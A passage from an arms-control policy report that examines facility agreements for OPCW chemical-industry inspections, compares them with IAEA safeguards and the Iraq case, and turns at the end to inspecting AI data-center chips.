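The rules on areas are simpler for Schedule 1 facilities, although their chemicals are more dangerous. The whole facility is subject to inspection because of those chemicals, so the negotiators do not have to choose between rooms. A Schedule 2 site may make dozens of lawful products, only one of them from a scheduled chemical, and the company can reasonably object to showing the others to foreign inspectors. The negotiators therefore have to work out which rooms and pipes are relevant to the inspection.

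The parties still have to settle where the facility ends. Under the Schedule 1 model, the agreement specifies the elements that make up the declared facility and their physical locations. Suppose a defence laboratory makes small amounts of sarin in one room and stores its samples in a cold room that it shares with other researchers. Inspectors get unimpeded access to the cold room if the description includes it; otherwise, they have to argue for access on another basis. A host that wanted to limit inspections would therefore try to draw the boundary tightly, and the OPCW's negotiators would need to watch for this.

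American practice comes closer to treating the two categories alike. The Schedule 1 template on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site grants unimpeded access to the declared facility. The Schedule 2 template grants the same access to the declared plants, and managed access to the rest of the site. The templates differ mainly in how much of the site the boundary encloses.

Inspectors can also take samples for more purposes at a Schedule 1 facility. The American Schedule 1 template allows sampling for whatever the inspection mandate requires, whereas sampling at a Schedule 2 site is meant to detect undeclared scheduled chemicals. This difference makes sense because a Schedule 1 facility may lawfully contain a nerve agent, and inspectors who find one still need to know whether it is the declared agent and whether the quantity is right.

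Monitoring instruments require more negotiation. If the OPCW wants to leave a device in place, the agreement has to cover where it goes, who maintains and repairs it, what support the host gives and how to prevent tampering. A company might fear that a technician's visit to service the device would turn into a second inspection, so the model agreement limits these visits. The team must be as small and the visit as short as the task allows, and neither may exceed the limits for an inspection. The visitors get access only to the monitoring system unless the host agrees to more.

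These clauses may go unused in some countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not expect on-site monitoring at the American facilities it regulates, although they are subject to it under the Convention.

Inventory markers are a simpler tool. Inspectors can attach them to equipment or containers while checking the stock, which makes it harder for a host to have the same drum counted twice. But inspectors have to remove the markers at the end of the inspection, so they can't use them to tell whether someone moved a vessel during the following two years.

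Inspectors may not run the plant themselves at either Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 facilities. This rule appears in a clause of the Schedule 1 model and, for Schedule 2, in a footnote to an annotated copy of the American template, the *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement*. Inspectors who want to see a pump running or a valve open have to ask the plant's staff to operate it.

### An invented example: 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol

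The site in this example and all the entries in its agreement are invented. The site has three plants. Plant 2 makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year in reactor R1, in 20 batches of 2 tonnes. The company sells most of it to ink makers and uses the rest in Plant 2 to make a textile chemical. R1 also makes other products at other times of the year. Plants 1 and 3 do not handle thiodiglycol.

At 40 tonnes a year, the site is well above the 10-tonne threshold for inspection.

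**Areas.** The negotiators take the eight kinds of area in Part VII, paragraph 28, and find the matching places in Plant 2.

| Kind of area in the Convention | Invented entry in Attachment 8 |
|---|---|
| Delivery and storage of feed chemicals | Unloading bay, tanks T1 and T2 |
| Preparation of feed chemicals before the reaction | Weighing room |
| Feed lines, with valves and flow meters | Lines from T1 and T2 to R1 |
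| Outside of reaction vessels and ancillary equipment | R1, its pumps and its condenser |
| Lines from the vessels to storage or further processing | Lines from R1 to product tank T3 and to the textile chemical unit |
| Control equipment | Control room, screens for R1 and its tanks |
| Waste and effluent handling | Effluent tank and gas scrubber |
| Handling of chemicals not up to specification | Store for rejected drums |

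All three plants share a control room, so the second part of the attachment adds that staff will switch off the screens for Plants 1 and 3 while inspectors are there, provided this is safe.

**Records.** Attachment 9 contains six entries:

- delivery notes and stock records for the feed chemicals;
- records of each thiodiglycol batch, with dates and quantities visible and temperatures covered;
- the stock ledger for tank T3 and the drum store;
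- dispatch notes, with a code in place of each customer's name;
- the log of thiodiglycol used for the textile chemical;
- records of waste and rejected product.

With these records, inspectors can check whether the quantities add up. Suppose the site began the year with 3 tonnes in stock and made 40, so it must account for 43 tonnes. The records account for all of it if the dispatch notes show 29 tonnes sold, the log shows 10 tonnes used on site, the waste records show half a tonne destroyed, and the ledger shows 3.5 tonnes left at the end of the year.

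The list includes the feed chemicals because the sum would still balance if the company had made an extra 15 tonnes and recorded none of it. If the site used enough feed chemicals to make 55 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the company would have to explain why it reported only 40. Inspectors don't need the reaction temperature for these checks. They may occasionally need to know who a customer is, so the key to the codes stays in the dual control container, and the team leader can read it under supervision.

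**Sampling.** Attachment 10 lists two sampling points the operators already use, a valve on the line to T3 and a tap on the effluent tank. A plant technician takes each sample while an inspector watches, then splits it into four parts, as in the American template. Inspectors analyse one part in the site's laboratory, with their instrument set to report only scheduled chemicals. They expect to find thiodiglycol, which the state has declared, but mustard gas would be a serious finding.

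**Equipment.** The parties fill in the table in Attachment 5 as follows.

| Item | Restriction | Reason | Alternative if inspectors need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Not in the reactor hall or near T1 and T2 | Safety: flammable vapour | Staff take pictures with the site's explosion-protected camera, and inspectors choose the view |
| Instrument for analysing samples | Only in the site's laboratory | Safety: flammable vapour | An inspector stays with each sample on its way to the laboratory |
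| Laptop | No connection to the site's network | Confidentiality | Staff print the listed records or show them on a site computer |
| Portable level gauge for tanks | None | None | Not needed |

An inspection under this agreement should involve fewer disputes. Inspectors don't have to persuade a safety officer to let them photograph R1, because the table already provides a camera and lets them control the view. Dispatch notes count as relevant, but inspectors don't get routine access to customers' names. The agreement also settles in advance who takes the sample and where it is analyzed. If four such questions each took two hours to settle on site, the agreement would save eight of the 96 hours.

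The harder disputes concern things that the negotiators described too narrowly or couldn't foresee. Suppose each batch of thiodiglycol occupies R1 for three days. Twenty batches take 60 days, and the listed records don't show how the reactor was used for the other 305. The company may consider this outside the inspectors' remit, since its other products contain no scheduled chemicals. But one aim of the inspection is to verify that nobody makes a Schedule 1 chemical at the site, and a reactor with 305 unexplained days is an obvious place to check. The inspectors have a good case for seeing at least an outline of its schedule, though they would have to argue it under the Convention. A better Attachment 9 would have included the reactor's full calendar, with code names for the other products.

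The company might also install a second reactor, R2, after the parties sign. Attachment 8 mentions only R1. If R2 is in the declared plant, the inspectors have the stronger case, because the main text makes the whole plant the focus of the inspection and prevails over the attachment. The host could still argue that the parties haven't agreed how inspectors may work near the new equipment. The two sides can update the attachment afterwards, but that would be too late for inspectors who have only a day left at the plant.

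The substitutes can also fail. The explosion-protected camera may produce a picture too dark to read, or a gas alarm may close the area around T1 and T2 for the whole visit. If the area is closed, the host would have to offer another way to check the stock, perhaps the level readings in the control room. The inspectors might reasonably object that those readings come from the company's own sensors, which they had planned to check with the portable gauge.

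## How inspections run without an agreement

Most OPCW inspections of the chemical industry take place at sites that usually have no facility agreement. Of the 196 industry inspections that the OPCW (2024) reported for 2023, 136 (69 per cent) were at Schedule 3 plant sites or other chemical production facilities, which have an agreement only if the host state asks for one. The share rose to 73.5 per cent in 2024, or 147 of 200 inspections (OPCW, 2025). The first inspection of a Schedule 2 site also takes place without an agreement, because inspectors start drafting the agreement during that visit.

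### The rules that apply at every site

Inspectors always bring an inspection mandate, which contains the Director-General's instructions for that inspection. Part II of the Verification Annex, which sets the general rules, requires the team to keep strictly to the mandate. A mandate can set the aims of an inspection, but OPCW headquarters may know too little about the plant to say which files or valves the inspectors should look at.

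The opening briefing fills part of this gap. Plant staff use maps and other documents to explain the site, its activities, the safety rules and the practical arrangements. The inspectors have to rely on the company's account for many points that the two sides would already have settled under an agreement.

The Convention's general rules already cover some of the subjects in a facility agreement's attachments. Site staff take photographs and samples at the inspectors' request, much as in the American template, but the two sides can agree to let the inspectors take a sample themselves. The host may also be present for any analysis done at the site.

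These rules can't take account of the hazards and layout of a particular plant. If the invented thiodiglycol site had no agreement, the inspectors could still ask for a picture of reactor R1, but they might learn about the flammable vapour only in the briefing and then have to wait while staff looked for a safe camera.

Much then depends on the government officials who accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority expects its escort officers to keep the inspection within the mandate and the Convention, protect the facility's confidential information, and clear up any doubts. These duties can conflict, since the easiest way to clear up a doubt may be to show inspectors a document the company wants to keep confidential. An agreement might have settled how to handle that document, but without one the officer has to decide on the spot.

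### Weaker rights at the lower tiers

The Verification Annex gives inspectors different rights at each kind of site, even when none of the sites has an agreement.

| Subject | Schedule 2 plant site | Schedule 3 plant site | Other chemical production facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Declared plant | Access under the general rules | Access under the general rules | The host may use managed access |
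| Rest of the site | Managed access | As much as both sides agree | As much as both sides agree |
| Records | Access, as appropriate, to check for diversion and compare production with the declaration | Only if both sides agree that access would help | Only if both sides agree that access would help |
| Sampling | The Convention calls for it | Optional | Optional |

At a Schedule 3 site, an inspector can see a production log only if the host agrees that it would help. The host of a Schedule 2 site has to provide access to records, so any dispute is about which ones are appropriate. An agreement is therefore more useful at a Schedule 2 site, where it can list the particular files that inspectors have a right to see. At a Schedule 3 site, it would mostly record permissions that the host could otherwise withhold, which may be why only the host can ask for an agreement there.

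The longer notice at the lower tiers partly makes up for the lack of an agreement. Five days' notice gives a company time to find its records, choose a meeting room and work out which equipment is safe to use. It also gives a dishonest company more time to hide something.

### Managed access

The rules of managed access are in Part X, Section C, of the Verification Annex. They govern challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at a site in another. Part VII, paragraph 25, also applies them to the parts of a Schedule 2 site outside the declared plant when there is no facility agreement.

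Under these rules, the inspectors and the host negotiate how much access the team gets to a particular place and what it may do there. The host may take measures to protect sensitive installations and confidential information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The section names several:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers and other electronics;
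- logging off computers and turning off devices that display data;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- asking inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms inside a sensitive building;
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

The list is not exhaustive, so a host can propose other measures. But the host must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and seizures. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use the rules to conceal a violation, but inspectors who can't see under a cover may find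 it hard to tell whether it is doing so.

Letting inspectors choose which rooms to see works better against large hidden stocks than small ones. Suppose the inspectors want to see twelve storerooms in Plant 3 of the invented site, and the company lets them choose any three. If only one room holds undeclared drums, inspectors who choose at random have a 25 per cent chance of finding them. If the drums are spread over four rooms, the chance of finding at least some of them rises to about 75 per cent. Inspectors may do better if they notice a clue, such as a new padlock. They would also want to watch the doors after choosing, so that nobody could move the drums.

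Rules written for challenge inspections don't fit routine ones perfectly. Section C requires the host to make every reasonable effort to show that a covered object is unrelated to the concern in the inspection request, but a routine inspection has no such request. The two sides would presumably have to refer instead to the general aims of a Schedule 2 inspection, which include checking that nobody at the site makes Schedule 1 chemicals. Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder for such a broad aim than for a specific accusation.

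Managed access gives inspectors substitutes, as the equipment table in a facility agreement does, but no one can test them beforehand. If the company discovers during an inspection that inspectors cannot read a sensor without learning a secret recipe, it has to find another solution in the time left.

### How many agreements exist

The OPCW's published figures show how many sites could have a facility agreement, but not how many do. At the end of 2024, the OPCW counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities and 229 Schedule 2 plant sites subject to inspection. If every state had met its obligations, all 28 Schedule 1 facilities would have an agreement. Anywhere from zero to 229 of the Schedule 2 sites could have one, depending on how many sites the host states and the Secretariat have excused from needing an agreement and how many agreements are unfinished.

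The chapters on industry verification in the OPCW's reports for 2023 and 2024 do not give the number of agreements or excused sites, and neither does the chapter on peaceful activities in the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). The Executive Council had approved two Schedule 1 agreements by the end of 1997, but that figure is a poor guide to the current number.

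The OPCW also publishes a yearly list of the international agreements it has registered. Twenty consecutive entries in the 2024 list, dated from September to December, include one arrangement for inspections at a particular site. That arrangement took effect on 7 October 2024 and covers GEKA, a company in Munster, Germany, that disposes of chemical warfare agents. Sixteen of the other entries concern financial contributions or trust funds. None of the twenty is for a Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 site. Because agreements have no fixed term, these entries can't show how many older ones remain in force.

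The Convention doesn't say when the host state and the Secretariat should excuse a Schedule 2 site from having a facility agreement. A likely candidate is a small site with one fixed production line, where it is obvious which rooms and records are relevant. The Secretariat might also want to save its negotiators for more complicated sites. These are guesses, and without the reasons for actual decisions it is hard to know whether excused sites are simpler or just belong to governments that prefer not to negotiate.

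### The inspection figures

The figures for 2023 and 2024 show how much effort the OPCW puts into each kind of industry inspection. An inspector-day is one day of one inspector's work.

| Kind of site | Inspections in 2023 | Inspector-days per inspection, 2023 | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection, 2024 | Share of inspectable sites visited in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 18.4 | 11 | 20.8 | 39% |
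| Schedule 2 | 49 | 16.5 | 42 | 18.0 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 8 | 10.3 | 10 | 9.8 | 3% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 128 | 8.9 | 137 | 8.3 | 3% |

Inspections took about twice as many inspector-days at sites where an agreement is compulsory or the default as at other sites. The time limits would probably produce a large difference even if no site had an agreement, so this difference doesn't mean that agreements make inspections longer.

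The inspectors' tasks also differ. They may have to account for the whole stock of a nerve agent at a Schedule 1 facility, while much of their work at the lower tiers is checking that the plant matches its declaration.

Inspector-days are also a poor measure of time spent at the plant. A team of four working for 24 hours would use four inspector-days, but inspections of other chemical production facilities averaged more than eight, presumably because the figure includes travel, preparation or writing the report. An agreement that saved a team three hours of argument might therefore not visibly change the figure.

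The results also don't distinguish inspections with agreements from those without them. In 2023 and 2024, the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", which are formal findings that oblige the Director-General to ask the state for clarification. Ten inspections in 2023 and 11 in 2024 raised issues that needed further attention, but the published totals don't show which categories they came from.

The longer record doesn't show whether agreements help either. By October 2022, the OPCW had conducted 521 inspections at Schedule 3 sites and 2,466 at other chemical production facilities without reporting an uncertainty. But it had also reported none at Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites since its previous review conference in 2018. The record also doesn't show whether inspectors found nothing because there was nothing to find or because they couldn't look closely enough.

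Inspectors find smaller errors without an agreement. In a significant number of Schedule 3 inspections, they found errors in declared details such as the site's address, operator, number of plants or production range. A briefing and a tour may be enough to discover many of these. In 2024, inspectors also visited three other chemical production facilities that turned out not to be subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations. Negotiating agreements for those three sites beforehand would have wasted time.

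### Whether agreements are dispensable

One could take the record at the lower tiers as evidence that inspections don't need facility agreements if the general rules are detailed enough. Sampling offers some support. Inspectors and the host have to agree on where to take a sample and how to analyse it, which is the kind of question a facility agreement would normally settle. But since 2012, the OPCW has taken and analysed samples during a limited number of inspections at lower-tier sites. It reported that its equipment worked there without major problems, even though the inspections are much shorter. Teams explain their methods to plant staff, partly to build confidence in the procedure.

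This is weak evidence, because sampling is rare. The OPCW's yearly figures for 2015 to 2024 add up to 1,923 industry inspections, of which 55, or just under 3 per cent, included sampling and analysis. A site is unlikely to have a dispute about sampling if inspectors don't ask for a sample. The OPCW could also have chosen lower-tier sites where it expected few difficulties.

Member states don't seem to treat missing agreements as an urgent problem. The OPCW's lists of topics for its 2023 and 2024 consultations on industry inspections include site selection, notice periods and a backlog of Schedule 2 inspections, but not facility agreements. The lists may be incomplete, and governments could have other reasons for not raising the subject.

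Alternatively, the lower tiers may need agreements less because inspectors do less there and visit less often. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would take about 37 years to make as many visits as there are Schedule 3 sites and about 32 years for other chemical production facilities, compared with five and a half years for Schedule 2 sites and two and a half for Schedule 1 facilities. The OPCW also found that Schedule 3 plants are usually hard to convert to making other scheduled chemicals, which makes them less of a risk.

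The American plants that destroyed the last declared chemical weapons were inspected much more heavily. In 2023, the OPCW used 2,572 inspector-days at three destruction facilities, more than at all 196 industry sites combined. When one of the plants, Blue Grass, added a step for separating rockets, the United States submitted changes to the plant's facility agreement. Updating an agreement for a single new step makes sense when inspectors are at the plant much of the time.

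This pattern has exceptions. Some of the plants classed as "other chemical production facilities" can make a wide range of chemicals, so their place in the lowest tier doesn't mean there is little to inspect. Some Schedule 3 sites have also received more frequent visits than Schedule 2 sites. The Schedule 3 sites that the OPCW had yet to inspect were all in one country, and the Convention limits how many inspections that country can receive each year, so the OPCW returned to sites elsewhere. Repeat visits rose from 47 per cent of Schedule 3 inspections in 2018 to 70 per cent by 2022.

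An agreement might have been worthwhile at those sites, but the OPCW dealt with the problem by cutting the number of inspections. It budgeted for 19 Schedule 3 inspections in 2021 and 10 in 2022.

Inspections at lower-tier sites show that inspectors can do a short check without an agreement, especially when the host can refuse much of what they might ask for. They don't show that a full Schedule 2 inspection would go as well without one, because a lack of disputes at a lower-tier site may only mean that inspectors had no right to insist.

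A better test would compare Schedule 2 sites that have agreements with those that the Secretariat and the host state have excused from having one, since the time limit and the main tasks are the same. Researchers would need data on how long the two sides argued about access and how often inspectors left without something they had asked for. The excused sites might still have fewer disputes because they were simpler. Comparing the first and second inspections of the same site would partly avoid this problem, but researchers would have to subtract the time the first team spent drafting the agreement.

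## Access beyond what was agreed in advance

The main objection to fixing access beforehand is that the agreed list could become the most that inspectors ever see. Both the inspectors and the company know from a facility agreement which places inspectors can count on seeing. If Attachment 8 lists only rooms in Plant 2, a company that wanted to make something forbidden would do it in Plant 3. Habit could make this worse, because after inspectors have seen the same ten rooms on every visit, asking for an eleventh looks like an accusation, and in time they may stop asking.

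The Convention's Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors "unimpeded access to the inspection site", but it defines that site as the area specified in the facility agreement, the inspection request or the mandate. A facility agreement that defines the site narrowly may therefore limit the inspectors' right of access.

If inspectors could never go beyond the list, a careful violator could avoid them by cheating somewhere that isn't on it. That would take extra work, since Plant 3 would need its own reactor and a supply of feed chemicals that doesn't appear in Plant 2's records, and more people would have to keep quiet. The Convention gives inspectors several ways to go beyond the list, shown here from weakest to strongest.

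| Way past the list | What sets it off | Who decides | What the host may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention prevails over the agreement | A conflict between the two texts | The host state and the OPCW, through talks; the Executive Council can help | Whatever the Convention itself lets it withhold |
| Access to other parts of a Schedule 2 site | A request by the inspectors, tied to something unclear | The host chooses what to show; the inspectors judge whether it answers the question | What the agreement's procedures protect, if it can clear up the question in another way |
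| Challenge inspection | A request by any member state | It goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it | Sensitive installations and information unrelated to the Convention |

### What the agreement cannot take away

The Convention takes precedence over every facility agreement. For Schedule 2 sites, Part VII, paragraph 24, also requires the agreement's inspection procedures to be consistent with the paragraphs that follow it, which cover access to the rest of the site, records, sampling, the areas to inspect and the length of the visit. A clause that barred inspectors from Plant 3 altogether would violate this requirement.

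The test is much less useful against an agreement that never mentions Plant 3, because an omission doesn't conflict with anything. Paragraph 25 also gives inspectors access to other parts of the site "in accordance with the facility agreement", which leaves part of the question to the negotiators. Suppose they agreed that the host may take 24 hours to answer each request for access to an unlisted building. The host could argue that this only regulates access, even though the wait would use up a quarter of a 96-hour inspection.

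Nobody at the plant can give a binding ruling on such an argument. Under Article XIV of the Convention, the host state and the OPCW settle disputes by consultation, and the Council may offer its help or recommend a time limit. The inspectors will usually have left before a dispute is settled, so the rule of precedence is useful mainly during drafting, when the OPCW can refuse a bad clause.

### The duty to clarify

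Part II, paragraph 51 is more practical for inspectors at the plant, because it lets them ask for clarification of any ambiguity that arises during the inspection. Suppose the stock ledger at the invented thiodiglycol site shows that 3 tonnes went to a storeroom in Plant 3, which the agreement doesn't list. The inspectors can ask the host state's representative about it, and the representative must provide whatever clarification is needed to resolve the ambiguity before the inspection ends. The representative might produce a dispatch note showing that the drums have since left, or open the storeroom.

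If the host's answer doesn't settle a question about an object or building within the inspection site, the inspectors can have that object or building photographed. If the question is still open when the inspection ends, they must notify headquarters immediately and include it in their report, which they have ten days to write. The report also describes how well the host cooperated. The Director-General then asks the state for an explanation and must inform the Executive Council without delay if the explanation doesn't remove the uncertainty.

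The inspectors can't make the host open the storeroom. If the host refuses and can't answer their question another way, their report will list it as unresolved, and the matter may go before 41 governments. An honest host would normally open the door to avoid this, but a host with something to hide might prefer the report.

It is less clear how much doubt inspectors need before they can ask to see another building. Since paragraph 25 ties access to the duty to clarify, a host can reasonably ask what the team finds unclear. This protects companies from inspectors who are merely curious, but it also favours a violator who keeps perfect records in Plant 2, because nothing there will point to Plant 3. The inspectors could reply that they have to check for Schedule 1 chemicals and that an unexplained building is itself ambiguous. The Convention doesn't define "ambiguity", so either reading is possible,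 and the OPCW's published figures don't show which one prevails.

Disputes over interview questions follow a similar procedure. If the host objects to a question as irrelevant and the team leader insists, the inspectors submit it in writing for a reply and may report a refusal. When monitoring instruments at a Schedule 1 facility show an anomaly, the Secretariat must first check whether the equipment has failed. If that doesn't explain the anomaly, it must find out what happened, with an immediate inspection if necessary.

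### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX in the OPCW's edition of the Convention, any member state may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member state to resolve a question about possible non-compliance, whether or not the site has been declared or has a facility agreement. The yearly cap on routine inspections of a Schedule 2 site doesn't limit this right.

The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, along with the information behind its concern. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all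 Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither state involved may vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least nine of the other members don't vote to stop it.

Inspectors may wait days for access after the 12-hour notice period. The two sides may first negotiate the boundary of the area to inspect, and Part X of the Verification Annex gives the host up to 108 hours after the team enters the country to provide access. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

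The host may use managed access, but it must still let inspectors establish the relevant facts. In their final report, the inspectors assess how much access the host gave. This report goes to all member states, whereas routine inspection reports are confidential. If the Council finds a violation, it can ask the state to correct it and recommend that the Conference suspend some of the state's rights. A state that abuses the procedure may have to pay part of the cost.

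The OPCW's staff, known as the Secretariat, cannot initiate an investigation under the Convention, as the Director-General reminded governments in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). An inspector who leaves a plant with a strong suspicion can report it, but a government has to decide whether to accuse another government.

As of 7 July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the latest official statement, the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had instead asked for missions set up case by case, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

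Governments have since used a milder procedure in Article IX, which lets a state ask another for an explanation through the Council. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia such a request on 5 March 2026 and that Russia responded eight days later. France (2026) told the Council that the five governments believe the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in prison with epibatidine, a frog toxin. If a request to the Council doesn't resolve a concern within 60 days, the state that raised it may ask for a special session of the Conference.

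A second case concerns Sudan. *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that some member states had asked for explanations under Article IX after press reports of a secret stock of chlorine weapons. The OPCW's Director-General said on 23 November 2026 that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help to investigate. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules and isn't an organic chemical, so a stock of it wouldn't by itself make a site subject to routine inspection.

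States may have gone so long without requesting a challenge inspection because an accusation is politically risky, the accused state could retaliate with one of its own, and inspectors who found nothing would embarrass the government that requested the inspection. The possibility of a challenge inspection could still deter violations even if none ever takes place, though that effect would be hard to measure.

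Many governments also haven't made the practical arrangements inspectors would need to travel on twelve hours' notice. According to the OPCW, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the airports or other points where inspectors would enter by 31 May 2025. States must also give inspectors two-year visas, and 20 had provided no usable information about visas.

### Facility attachments in nuclear inspections

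The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has much longer experience with agreements for individual sites. Its standard safeguards agreement for states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons (document INFCIRC/153) dates from the early 1970s. Each state's agreement has detailed arrangements under it, including a "facility attachment" for each nuclear plant.

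To prepare an attachment, the state first gives the IAEA information about the plant's design. The IAEA uses this to divide the plant into areas where it can measure the nuclear material going in and out. It also selects "strategic points", where measurements, cameras and seals should together provide all the information it needs under normal conditions. Inspectors then do much the same calculation as for the 43 tonnes of thiodiglycol. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for", and a large amount needs an explanation.

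The agreement gives routine inspectors access only to the strategic points and the plant's records. West Germany, Japan and other countries with large civilian nuclear industries had wanted such limits because they worried about their commercial secrets and resented inspections that the nuclear powers would largely escape. The limit was probably one of the concessions needed to get them to accept inspections at all.

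As an exception to the limit, INFCIRC/153 let the IAEA seek a "special inspection" at other locations if it concluded that it didn't have enough information to do its job. The inspection required the state's agreement, but in an urgent case the IAEA's Board of Governors could call on the state to act. Before 1991, the IAEA had never used this power to look for secret nuclear work at an undeclared location.

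### What Iraq hid, and where

Under a safeguards agreement dating from 1972, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research reactors and stores of nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a large nuclear complex near Baghdad. In November 1990, they again found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq, and inspectors uncovered a large weapons programme.

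Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, where Iraqi scientists researched uranium enrichment and separated a few grams of plutonium in buildings that the IAEA didn't inspect. IAEA inspectors visited the complex, but their routine access was limited to the agreed points. This part of the case supports the objection to fixed lists. A right to enter any building at Tuwaitha would have made the work riskier for Iraq, although Iraq could have moved it elsewhere, as it did when it moved its centrifuge research to another site, Rashdiya, in the late 1980s.

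Part of the plutonium came from uranium that the scientists had secretly irradiated in a reactor under IAEA inspection. The inspectors had access to the right building but missed what happened between their visits. Adding rooms to the list would not have helped, but more frequent visits or better instruments might have.

The largest facilities were outside Tuwaitha. Iraq was installing an industrial plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium with electromagnets and building a second one at Ash Sharqat. It was developing the weapon itself at Al Atheer. Iraq had declared none of these sites to the IAEA, so none had a facility attachment, and even a perfect one for Tuwaitha would not have helped the IAEA find them. The IAEA needed information about where to look and a right to go there. The rules at the time also let a state wait to provide a new plant's design information until 180 days before nuclear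 material arrived, so it could build much of the plant before it had to tell the IAEA anything.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had the same problem in Syria. The OPCW reports that by the end of 2023, Syria had amended its first declaration 19 times, adding a weapons factory, four research facilities and five warfare agents. In August 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, weapons experts who had worked for it told the OPCW about a location with undeclared items, and inspectors used that information to go there in early 2026 (OPCW, 2026). By May, they had found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons in the country, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

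### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's main response to Iraq was the Model Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, including those without nuclear material. It must also report uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and certain research.

IAEA inspectors may then go to any place on a nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is happening there. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, but only two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They don't have to point to an ambiguity first, so this right of access is stronger than the duty to clarify in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA can also use it without waiting for one government to accuse another.

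The protocol helps less with places like Tarmiya. The IAEA may ask to take environmental samples at any location it names, because nuclear work tends to leave traces. A state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a nearby place or by other means. This gives inspectors a legal basis for requesting access, but they still need a reason to choose one location out of a whole country. States may also refuse to join the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

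The protocol keeps a form of managed access, so a company can still protect commercial secrets and a government can still hide information that would help others build a weapon. These protections must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion. The IAEA therefore gained access to the whole site, but not necessarily to every file or machine on it.

### Which clauses make a minimum and which make a limit

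The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that an agreement should list the access inspectors will always get and give them a quick way to ask for more without the host having to approve their reasons. A few words in each clause can determine whether inspectors have that option.

| Subject | Wording that makes a guaranteed minimum | Wording that makes a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed places and records | Inspectors see these routinely, without prejudice to their other rights | Inspectors see only these |
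| Boundary | The whole site, with a description of every building | The rooms where the declared work takes place |
| Reason for going further | None, or a doubt that the inspectors judge for themselves | One that the host accepts as relevant |
| Time to respond | A few hours | No deadline, or one longer than the visit |
| Refusal | The host offers a substitute, and the inspectors report whether it was enough | The host gives its reasons |
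| Places outside the agreement | A separate right of access that the agreement can't change | No other right of access |

By this standard, the OPCW's agreement for a Schedule 2 site mostly sets a minimum for inspectors' access. Its lists don't cancel inspectors' other rights, it covers the whole site, and it doesn't apply to challenge inspections. Its weakness is that inspectors can go further only if something is unclear, and the host can dispute whether anything is. INFCIRC/153, by contrast, set a limit on routine access by using the word "only".

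Inspectors seem better off with a shorter list of rooms and a real right to go beyond it than with a longer list and no such right. Strict limits may persuade a company to accept a longer list, and may persuade governments to join a treaty they would otherwise reject, as probably happened with some in the 1970s. But access to the extra rooms adds little if a violator can simply use an unlisted one, and managed access can address much of what worries the company about inspectors going beyond the list.

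A well-worded right of access isn't enough if nobody uses it. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections throughout the years when Iraq was building its nuclear programme, but did not use it there. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, the country refused, and the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council. The refusal at least led to a formal finding of non-compliance, but by then the request for access had become a diplomatic crisis.

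An agreement could make such requests routine by letting inspectors pick a few unlisted rooms at random on every visit. If a site has 50 unlisted rooms and inspectors choose two each time, they have a 4 per cent chance of entering a particular room on one visit and about a 34 per cent chance over ten. At a Schedule 2 site, ten visits would take more than fifty years at the 2024 rate, so random choice would help much more where inspectors come every month. It would not help them find a secret factory or an undeclared data center elsewhere in the country. For those sites, the treaty itself would have to give inspectors a right of access that doesn't depend on a site agreement, and they would need someone to tell them where to go.

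## Agreeing access to data center racks and chips

AI chips are in some ways easier to account for than thiodiglycol, because each chip has a serial number and a data center can't make more. A facility agreement for a data center would probably start with a count of the chips. Inspectors would check that the declared chips are there, that nobody has added or removed any, and that the site's power, cooling and network links fit the declaration.

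### What researchers propose for visits to data centers

Inspectors wouldn't need much new technology to inspect racks and chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it warns that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

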